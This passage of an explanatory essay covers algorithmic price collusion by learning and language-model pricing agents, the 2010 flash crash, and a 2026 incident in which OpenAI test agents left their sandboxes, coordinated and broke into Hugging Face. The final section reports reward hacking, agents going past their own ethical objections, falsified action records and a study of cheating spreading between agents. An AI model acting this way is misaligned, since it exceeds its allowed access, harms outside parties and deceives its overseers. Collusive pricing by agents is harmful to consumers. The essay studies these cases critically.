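Fish and colleagues also tested why the models avoided cutting prices. The models sometimes warned in their notes against starting a price war, so the researchers went back to early rounds of finished runs, replaced a model's notes with such a warning, and had it choose a price again. It chose prices about 0.04 higher on average. Sentences in favour of undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. The experiments show that the notes affect prices, but not that worry about price wars explains most of the result, because only 239 of about 88,000 sentences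 in the notes used the phrase "price war".

The models also retaliated much more gently than the Q-learning programs. When a competitor's price fell by 10 cents, a model lowered its own price in the next round by about one cent under the first set of instructions and about a fifth of a cent under the second. Such a mild response would do little to deter a seller determined to undercut.

### Why the newer experiments disagree

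Shops in a real market are unlikely to run identical programs with identical instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much the result depends on this similarity. They used DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and varied how far ahead it was instructed to look, how much of its competitor's price history it could see, and which competitors it faced.

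| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient model, one short-sighted model | 10% |
| One model with more price data, one with less | 7% |
| One patient model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

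Most of these differences between sellers lowered prices a good deal. A difference in model size did not, because the larger model tended to set a high price and the smaller one followed. Collusion therefore looks fragile when firms have different aims or information, or when there are more than a few of them.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) got a different result by varying which company supplied the model. Lee put four sellers in a market and used cheap versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. Four copies of Claude reached 79 percent of the possible profit gain and four copies of Gemini reached 72 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the weak result that Keppo and colleagues found for four sellers. DeepSeek reached 24 percent. GPT's gain was slightly negative because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying.

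Mixing the models did not reliably help customers. The average gain was 31 percent in mixed markets and 40 percent in uniform ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. Gemini and Claude had a higher gain together, at 92 percent, than either had alone. Only the market with one model from each supplier had a clearly lower gain, at 2 percent, and that result is less certain after accounting for the number of mixtures Lee tested.

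The two studies are less contradictory than they look, because "different" has a different meaning in each. A short-sighted seller has a reason to undercut competitors, and a seller who can't see a competitor's prices can't respond to a cut. Two models from different companies may still have the same aim and the same information, in which case the difference in brand need not make them compete.

Whether prices stay high also depends on how a firm sets up its model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) uses a harsher market, in which the products are identical and the cheaper shop gets every customer. Models that chose a new price every round, after reading the full record of both shops' prices, still kept prices high. Other models received a summary of their own profits and updated a range of prices only every 25 rounds. When two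 of these faced each other, prices fell towards the competitive level. Sellers can easily hold a high price if each can see the other doing the same, but this is much harder to recognise from a summary of their own profits.

The same instructions can also produce different results in different models. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the comparison using DeepSeek-V3.1. The first set of instructions again led to higher prices than the second, but average prices under the second were below the competitive level. Many language models collude in a small market with visible prices, but no one can yet predict which ones will.

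### Slow learning and honest mistakes

Sceptics object that the programs learn too slowly to matter. In a typical setting, the Q-learning programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. If a round lasted five minutes, that would take eight years, and few markets stay the same for that long. Firms could train programs in simulation first, but what a program learns with one partner transfers badly to another. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though not quite to 85 percent.

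This objection is strong for Q-learning in ordinary shops. It is weaker in financial markets, where programs can interact millions of times in a few days, and it barely applies to language models. In Lee's markets, four copies of Claude usually settled on a high price within 15 rounds.

The high prices may also not be collusion. A program may charge too much because it has failed to learn which price would earn more, which Calvano and colleagues call "collusion by mistake". In their account, a program that ignores its competitors will misjudge how many customers leave when it raises its price, and may therefore set the price too high. In an older experiment with Q-learning, programs without memory kept output even further below the competitive level than programs with memory did, although programs without memory can't punish competitors.

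The distinction between mistakes and real tacit collusion matters because high prices set by mistake are unstable. If a rival's price is high by mistake, a firm with better software can undercut it and keep the profit. Under real tacit collusion, a firm that cuts its price alone loses money, so better software gives it no reason to cut.

The Q-learning programs pass this test fairly well. In about half the sessions, each program responded to the other in the best possible way, and in the rest they came very close. Researchers later disputed whether this holds for other ways of learning. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the disagreement came from differences in how programs explore. They maintained that programs that try prices at random learn genuine collusion.

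Language models do less well on it. After the first 30 rounds, the Gemini and Claude sellers in Lee's experiment responded to a new undercut by lowering their own prices only about one time in five. In that market, a seller that drops to 1.50 while three others stay at the monopoly price raises its profit for the round from 0.20 to 0.34. Undercutting would therefore often have been profitable, but most of the models had stopped trying it. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, every seller stayed at 3.00, the price it had happened to start with. At that price, each earned less than half the competitive profit, while the models' notes described the arrangement as stable cooperation.

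Some of the high prices in these experiments result from the programs failing to compete, without any threat to retaliate against price cuts. Customers overpay whether or not there is such a threat, until someone corrects the mistake.

### What the owners want

Firms may also buy pricing software because it raises prices. If they do, the high prices are an outcome the owners intended.

Pricing software can raise local petrol prices by the same amount whether or not a station owner intends it to. If she installs the software to save time and never expects it to affect competition, the rise is an unanticipated consequence. If she expects the rise but would have bought the software anyway, it is a foreseen side effect. If she buys the software because her competitors use it and she has heard that prices stay up when everyone does, she intends the high prices as a means to profit.

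Every owner asked for higher profits, even if none of them wanted the programs to collude. That makes this case different from the smog in the valley, which does no household any good.

There is little evidence about why firms adopt pricing programs. The German results count against the simplest suspicion, that station owners bought the software to raise prices, because margins did not rise when only one of two rivals adopted it. Firms also have good competitive reasons to buy such programs. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, language models earned more than standard learning programs, often by undercutting them. A firm might adopt a model for that reason and find prices staying high only after its rivals have done the same. Profitable programs could also spread through selection, without any owner knowing why they are profitable.

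This ignorance is hard to maintain, though. An owner who didn't expect higher margins will see them in the year-end accounts. If the owner then keeps using the software, the effect is at least foreseen. A software supplier with many competing customers is even better placed to notice it.

The programs in these experiments count as actors because each chooses its own prices in pursuit of a goal. But the high prices are an emergent outcome, since no program could keep them up alone, and in Germany no station did. Any seller can cut its own price, but it will lose profit where rivals retaliate, and no seller can end high prices across the market. The state could in principle, but it would need grounds to act.

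### A law that looks for an agreement

The main American rule against collusion, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, all of which require some kind of agreement. A shopkeeper who sees a competitor's price and decides not to undercut it has not made an agreement, and a court could hardly order shopkeepers to ignore each other's prices. Lawmakers and courts could tolerate this gap partly because they thought people would rarely manage tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without an agreement.

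Pricing programs make the gap larger. The Q-learning programs left no trace of an arrangement because they hadn't made one. Fish and colleagues describe a careful merchant who asks ChatGPT whether it would lead him to collude with other sellers. When they asked it themselves, it said no. Several merchants could take the same precaution in good faith and still end up with collusive prices. Officials have begun to say that this won't excuse them. In 2026, Daniel Glad, a senior criminal enforcement official at the US Department of Justice, said, "'The model did it' is not compliance."

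So far, cases and new laws have mostly dealt with competitors who share software or data. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose program used landlords' private information to recommend rents to their competitors. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' recent private data to recommend rents. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, prices fell when one seller had less price data, which offers some support for that remedy. The courts have not treated shared software as unlawful in itself. In 2025, in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing program.

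California and New York have gone further. Since January 2026, California has banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and has banned pressing others to adopt the prices it recommends. It also made such lawsuits easier to begin, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers landlords whose software gathers data from competing owners and recommends rents. It applies to people who act with reckless disregard as well as those who act knowingly, which matters if the usual defence is that nobody meant to collude. Neither law clearly covers two shops that use separate programs and read each other's public prices, as in most of the experiments.

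Calvano and colleagues point out that investigators can demand a copy of a firm's pricing software and test it in a simulated market to see what it does when a competitor cuts its price. Investigators could never test people this way. But if only one firm's conduct counts, the test may single out the wrong firm. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise prices, while DeepSeek priced slightly below it and took a larger share of the profit.

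Telling programs not to collude seems to achieve little. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this in a market where language models chose how much of several goods to sell and could collude by dividing the goods between them. Prohibiting collusion in the models' instructions did not reliably reduce it. A monitoring system that imposed penalties when market results suggested collusion reduced severe cases from 50 percent of runs to 5.6 percent. Garra found that a warning lowered prices somewhat, while charging sellers for the expected damages brought prices close to the competitive level. But to set such a charge in a real market, a regulator would have to know the competitive price, which in the laboratory comes from a formula.

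## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, with no news to explain either move. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost about 1,000 points. In this "flash crash", programs with different owners helped push prices down faster than anyone could follow, whereas the pricing programs that learned to collude needed many rounds to settle on high prices. The computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell cite the crash in their classification of risks from AI.

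In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures. Their staffs published a joint report on the crash in October 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes the report.

### From 2:32 to 3:00

The crash began in a futures contract called the E-mini, whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole market or insure against a fall. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day, and the E-mini traded only on an electronic exchange run by CME Group in Chicago.

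Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time the Dow was down about 2.5 percent, and standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as insurance for shares it owned. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute. It ignored the price and how long the sale had been going on. Within the previous year, the same company had made a sale at least as large using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts in that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for the 75,000 sold on 6 May.

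At first there were enough buyers. Some were long-term investors, and others were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and rarely hold much for long. Arbitrageurs, who profit from small price differences between markets, also bought E-minis in Chicago while selling the matching shares or index funds elsewhere, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

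The high-frequency traders had soon built up about 3,300 contracts, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. The E-mini fell 3 percent in those four minutes. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders then traded mostly with one another, in what the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 percent in about 15 seconds. In *Flash Crash Conference*, a 2011 speech, CME's chief operating officer, Durkin, said the last six index points of the fall took five milliseconds. About 400 contracts changed hands in that time because of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a certain level.

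At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose by more than 40 points in three minutes.

Individual shares were still in trouble. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had programs that paused automatically after large price moves. Their staff then had to work out whether the data were wrong, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms offered to buy less, and many withdrew completely. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with "stub quotes", token bids as low as a penny that dealers posted only because the rules required them to quote a price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49, and at $39.51 by 2:50. Most shares were back at sensible prices by 3:00, and the main indices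 closed about 3 percent down on the day.

### How selling can speed itself up

The 9 percent rule is less cautious than it looks. A seller who makes up only a small part of the trading shouldn't overwhelm the buyers, but the rule counts every trade, including repeated trades in contracts that the program itself has just sold.

Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute whatever happens, and let *k* be the number of times each contract the program sells changes hands within the minute, counting the first sale. Then:

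program's sales = 0.09 × total volume in the previous minute

total volume = 10,000 + *k* × program's sales

| Minute | Program's sales if *k* = 1 | Program's sales if *k* = 6 | Program's sales if *k* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 4,056 |

If buyers keep what they buy, the program's sales level off at once. If each contract changes hands six times, sales level off at a little under 2,000 a minute. Once *k* is above 1/0.09, or about 11, sales keep growing until the order is finished or something interrupts it. The program has no fault in any of the three columns, which differ only in what other traders do with the contracts.

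The real program did speed up. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or about 2,700 a minute, and the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes afterwards, or about 6,700 a minute. But the faster selling came while prices were rising, so the loop can't explain the fall by itself. Prices fell because the program kept selling into a market where volume was high and few traders wanted to hold what they bought.

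### Ordinary behaviour by the fast traders

Many people suspected that the high-frequency traders had caused the crash or made it worse by pulling out of the market. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested this in *The Flash Crash* (2017), using records of every E-mini transaction on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by trading pattern. Of the accounts that bought and sold all day while holding very little, they classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers.

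The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. Waddell & Reed was selling 75,000, so these firms could pass the contracts on but were not going to absorb a sale of that size.

The researchers also compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in the price. On the three calm days, the high-frequency traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell. They did the same during the crash. The market makers' pattern changed, although as a group they kept the contracts they had bought until after the pause. So the high-frequency traders did not leave the market or malfunction. Selling 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings was routine for them, but this time it coincided with a further steep fall in the price.

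This paper doesn't independently confirm the regulators' account, because the joint report drew on an early version of it and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

### Disagreement about the cause

On the day the joint report appeared, CME Group (2010), which had its reputation to protect, denied that the large sale was to blame. It pointed out that the seller accounted for less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and did more than half of its selling during the recovery.

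Both facts matter, but the first is weaker than it sounds. In the first minute covered by the table's last column, the program makes only 900 of 20,800 trades, or about 4 percent, but its contracts account for more than half of the volume because they are traded repeatedly. Net selling is a better measure. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers together sold about 80,000 more contracts than they bought, and Waddell & Reed's 35,000 were about 44 percent of that.

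Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program only waited for buyers to come to it, which would make it an unlikely cause of the crash. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen obtained the seller's trading data and found that it did not always wait. Kirilenko and colleagues report that about half of its orders were market orders, which sell at once at the best price available.

Menkveld and Yueshen have a different explanation for why the sale did so much damage. Normally a large seller in Chicago reaches buyers everywhere, because arbitrageurs buy from it and quickly resell in other markets. If the arbitrageurs stop, as Menkveld (2017) explains, "A large seller only meets local buyers." Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* (2019) offers what they call suggestive evidence that this link between markets broke down. Such a breakdown would explain why a sale that the market as a whole might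 have absorbed was too much for one exchange.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the orders waiting on the exchange as well as the completed trades. They found the data consistent with the regulators' explanation that a large, badly timed sale in an already nervous market caused the crash. They also compared the day with 9 August 2011, when the market was again tense and the exchange handled more messages than ever before. No such crash occurred that day, so heavy message traffic is not enough to cause one.

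The arbitrage explanation mostly supplements the regulators' account, and it is hard to explain the crash without the large sale. How much each factor contributed will probably remain uncertain, because nobody can rerun the day with one factor removed and outside researchers don't have the trading programs' code.

### Navinder Sarao's false orders

When the joint report came out, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". In April 2015 police in London arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader whom American authorities accused of contributing to the crash.

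Sarao was spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel so that other traders would misjudge supply or demand. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he used a program that placed four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the market and shifted them whenever the price moved, so that hardly any went through. On the day of the crash, the program changed its orders more than 81,000 times and sold 81 contracts. The false orders were worth up to about $200 million and made up 20 to 29 percent of all the sell orders waiting on the exchange. Sarao cancelled them at 2:40, a minute before the steepest part of the fall began.

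The U.S. Department of Justice (2015) accused Navinder Sarao of trying to profit by making prices artificially low. The prosecutors' theory did not require that he wanted a crash, since he profited from price swings and used the same method over several years, on days when the market did not crash.

It's much less clear whether the false orders mattered. The CFTC's expert, the finance professor Terrence Hendershott, concluded that they contributed to the imbalance between sell and buy orders before the crash, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*. Sarao admitted this in a 2016 settlement with the CFTC. His admission is good evidence of what he did, but he was in no position to know what moved the market. Aldrich and colleagues found that orders that far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. They thought the crash would probably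 have happened without Sarao, and that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. But they could not rule out that some firms' programs reacted to the false orders and drove other traders away.

Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in January 2020, after prosecutors praised his help in catching other market cheats. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* noted that how much he had contributed to the crash was still in dispute at the time.

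Nobody intended the crash, but Sarao did intend to deceive other traders that day and profit at their expense. If his orders contributed to the crash, the crash was an unanticipated consequence of a deliberate crime. In that case, prosecuting spoofers could prevent some crashes, but not those caused by an honest company's badly chosen selling program.

James Moser, then the CFTC's acting chief economist, told Treasury & Risk (2015) that the investigators of 2010 had the exchange's complete record of orders but were not looking for spoofing. In his 2011 speech, Durkin said that CME's review had found no evidence of improper or illegal activity. The belief that everyone had acted innocently therefore lasted nearly five years, partly because nobody had checked for spoofing.

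### What made the damage reversible

Waddell & Reed could have prevented its part in the crash by choosing a different program, and it had good reason to, since selling into a collapsing market is expensive. Its program applied a fixed rule, so it was a tool rather than an actor, and the same was probably true of most of the programs it traded with. No single high-frequency trader could have stopped the fall by holding on to a few hundred contracts.

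CME could stop the E-mini's fall because it had written a rule beforehand. The final drop took five milliseconds, too little time for a person to decide to halt trading. Under the rule, the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds if a chain of stop orders was about to move the E-mini by more than six index points. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and then an auction set a new starting price.

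The regulators and CME credit the pause with ending the fall. The timing supports them, since the E-mini stopped falling at that second, while some shares, which had no such rule, kept falling for minutes. But Aldrich and colleagues found another possible reason for the recovery. Reports of trades in a large index fund had been arriving later and later. Soon after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the system began to label the reports as late. Traders who had held back because the data looked wrong may then have returned. If so, the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not enough on its own.

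Pauses in trading also caused some of the damage. Each firm was prudent to stop its own programs, but when many did so at once, shares had almost no buyers. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, and orders went to other exchanges that had even fewer buyers. Circuit breakers, which are rules that halt trading after a large price move, work better when they stop everyone together. The market-wide circuit breakers were not triggered because they required a 10 percent fall, and the market fell by less than that.

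In June 2010 the SEC approved a new circuit breaker that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five minutes. It applied at first to companies in the S&P 500. Durkin objected that halting shares one at a time would make it hard to tell what an index was worth, and argued for halting linked markets together.

After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. This helped people who had sold for a penny, but not those who had sold at half price. It also left some traders exposed, because they had balanced a cancelled trade with one that was not cancelled. Most of the recovery happened without cancellations, because anyone who knew roughly what Accenture was worth could make money by buying it cheaply.

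Financial authorities worry that AI could make such episodes more likely. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and react in the same way under stress. It also said that a trading model might learn that it profits from market turmoil and act to make turmoil more likely. If a model chose this strategy itself, it would count as an actor, and the turmoil would be intended as a means to profit, even if no person had wanted it.

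Those models would at least be trading where circuit breakers exist. Other settings may have no similar safeguard. CME could stop every E-mini trade because all of them went through its computers, and it could recognise trouble from the price alone. Cancelling trades required a complete record and rules that both sides had accepted in advance.

Suppose many hospitals use AI agents that order extra saline whenever deliveries run late. The extra orders delay deliveries further, so the agents order still more. The orders go to dozens of suppliers, and no supplier can halt the orders going to the others. People may notice after a week or two and agree to cancel the surplus orders, but that won't help the patients who needed saline in the meantime.

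## The OpenAI test agents that broke into Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets and shares them with developers, though nobody had told them to. Unlike the selling program in the flash crash, which followed a fixed rule, these agents chose their own steps, and many wrote at the time that they had gone beyond their assignment. That makes it harder than in the earlier cases to say whether the harm was unintended.

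### What each party wanted

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must break into a practice program through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company runs such tests to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it will need. If a model refused to hack, the test would not measure its ability, so OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards. The company intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

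The agents were trying to get a passing score. About 95 percent of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that customers use. From 8 July, many agents left their isolated environments and coordinated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the break-in. The figure of 700 comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

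The agents targeted Hugging Face, which was not involved in the test, because it stored files that might help them. Its staff found the intrusion, shut it down and reported it to law enforcement before they knew whose agents were responsible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company had found no tampering with its public models. When the staff tried to study the attack with commercial AI models, they were blocked by the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish defenders from attackers.

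On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. According to its technical report, OpenAI found evidence three days later that the intruder came from its own test.

### Why a broken task rewards cheating

The agents' cheating was a form of reward hacking. In a well-known case from about ten years ago, a program learning to play a boat-racing game learned to score points by hitting the same targets over and over, and it never finished the race. A score is a proxy for skill, just as a thumbs-up was a proxy for usefulness in the ChatGPT case. But the flattering model could only write answers, while an agent with tools can look for weaknesses in the test itself, and a more capable agent finds more of them.

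Training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, which causes trouble when a task is broken. The scores below are invented, and 1 is a full pass.

| Task | Average score for honest work | Average score for cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Broken | 0 | 0.05 |
| Broken, with half marks for reporting the fault | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Training strongly favours honest work on the solvable task. On the broken task, the only behaviour that ever scores is a cheat that works once in twenty tries, so training makes cheating more likely even though it usually fails. Giving half marks for reporting the fault would reverse this. OpenAI is now extending scoring of this kind, which rewards a model for identifying a broken task or stopping safely.

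OpenAI's training runs are so large that some broken tasks get through by accident. In May, for example, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents it could not open. In another training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward. After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed its records and found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who explains that when a scoring program misses a cheat, it rewards the cheat and so makes it more likely next time.

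ExploitGym gave such a model many opportunities to cheat. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Part of the gap is probably because an agent with an unsolved task keeps working, and OpenAI found that agents that worked longer were more likely to join the discussions. Many of the tasks may have been impossible, since ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent can't be solved through the intended flaw.

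The break-in didn't improve the agents' scores. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing the hacking. But they had read the creators' paper about the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had got the answer. OpenAI's version didn't, so they could have submitted their answers and passed. Instead they spent days trying to get around a check that didn't exist, and most joined the attack on Hugging Face at least partly to learn how the supposed check worked.

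### What the agents wrote, and who read it

Most of the evidence about the agents' aims comes from their chains of thought, the text a model writes to itself while it works. In one example from METR, an agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In another, from OpenAI, an agent decided it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on.

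Some agents refused to take part, and one called the others' conduct "clearly unethical". Others followed one rule while breaking a larger one. For example, one agent asked the others for consent to email a real researcher and request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as manipulation of a person outside the test, and the first one obeyed, although both were already using systems they had no right to use.

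OpenAI and METR both published their findings on 26 August. They agree on the main events but describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI stresses that the agents were trying to cheat by looking up solutions. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' work. METR had no time to check the classifications carefully, and the two motives are hard to separate. Still, METR's account fits better with OpenAI's own report that most of the agents already had the correct answer.

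OpenAI's and METR's accounts also give different impressions of how much the agents' scruples mattered. OpenAI quotes several agents that walked away or objected, but METR found that this was unusual. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined it. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried.

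OpenAI's technical report calls the break-in the product of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination may have been rare, but agents had been reaching the internet and leaving one another messages without permission since May. By mid-October, as Forlini reports, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents of agents misbehaving, most from May or June, and had often taken months to discover or disclose them. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, Anthropic and Meta later said that their own systems had gone rogue too, which makes it hard to blame one company's carelessness alone.

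Neither investigation was fully independent of OpenAI. In one, the company was examining its own conduct. For the other, it supplied the METR team's data, chose the dates the team could cover and removed some details before publication. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and says it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. Its team had six days on site and over a thousand very long transcripts, so it left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the break-in. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation". GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

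The transcripts were not entirely reliable either, because in about 7 percent of them agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The cases METR found were small trials meant to fool the scoring program, and the agents rarely wrote about hiding anything from people, but successful deceptions would be the hardest to find.

### How cheating spreads

"Peers doing it" may be an excuse the model picked up from human writing, or it may describe what changed the agent's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments on this question, involving 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played.

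Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible. An agent could be honest by reporting the fault or submitting correct code that failed, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the faulty test expected. Some agents could open a record of their teammates' work, which usually labelled each program as accepted or rejected.

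The figures below come from several of the experiments, all with the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The jump from 4 to 94 percent overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. Those agents worked in live teams, and when one member is tempted to cheat on a problem, the others are too, so agents who saw a cheat in the record would cheat more often even if nobody copied anything. Vaid ruled this out in another experiment by planting the record, and the effects were still very large. One accepted cheat raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent in GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 percent in GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58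 percent in GPT-5.6 Terra.

Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission to cheat. This is especially well supported by a test in which agents had no cheat to copy. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. But agents also copied cheats that the record labelled as rejected, so cheats probably spread partly because they show agents how to pass. Agents often wrote that they copied a cheat because it had been accepted earlier. Vaid gives this less weight than the experiments with labels, since a model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behavior. The same caution applies to everything the Hugging Face agents wrote.

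Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheat in each network, and showed each agent the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On one problem, cheating rose from 11 percent of agents to 30 percent over three further rounds, but reached only 12 percent where planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Cheating did not spread on a second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

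Warnings worked much better before a cheat had gained acceptance. In teams that saw a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82 percent did if it was already marked as accepted in the record. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat mostly stayed within one conversation. Among agents that had seen one, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39 percent cheated.

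Most of these experiments used one model and began with a planted cheat, and all used the same kind of programming task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so models differ a great deal. Vaid mentions other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, which suggests that which model copies more depends on the setting.

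The results show why tests of single agents can mislead. If each agent has a 7 percent chance of cheating when it works alone, and their choices are independent, the chance that at least one agent in a team of 16 cheats is 1 − 0.93^16, or about 69 percent. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once. If the system accepts one agent's cheat and shows it to the others, the 7 percent rate no longer reliably predicts whether any of them will cheat.

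### Does an agent that plans each step intend the harm?

The agents chose to break in to get a passing score, so if they intended anything, they intended the break-in. The harm to Hugging Face, including exposed data and staff working around the clock, was no use to them, so at most it was a side effect that some of them foresaw. One agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because it saw serious ethical risks in doing so, but it kept using the stolen access.

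There is a good case for taking "intended" literally. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that someone who intends to do something, rather than merely wishing for it, works out the means, rules out conflicting plans, and keeps trying when the first attempt fails. The agents did all of this. They divided up the work, waited when another agent asked them to, and looked for a new route when the old one closed. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. When the agents it had assigned to look for a connection found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, though METR notes that it may just have run out of time. If it did lose interest, its conduct depended on what it expected the break-in to achieve, which is how we recognise an intention in a person.

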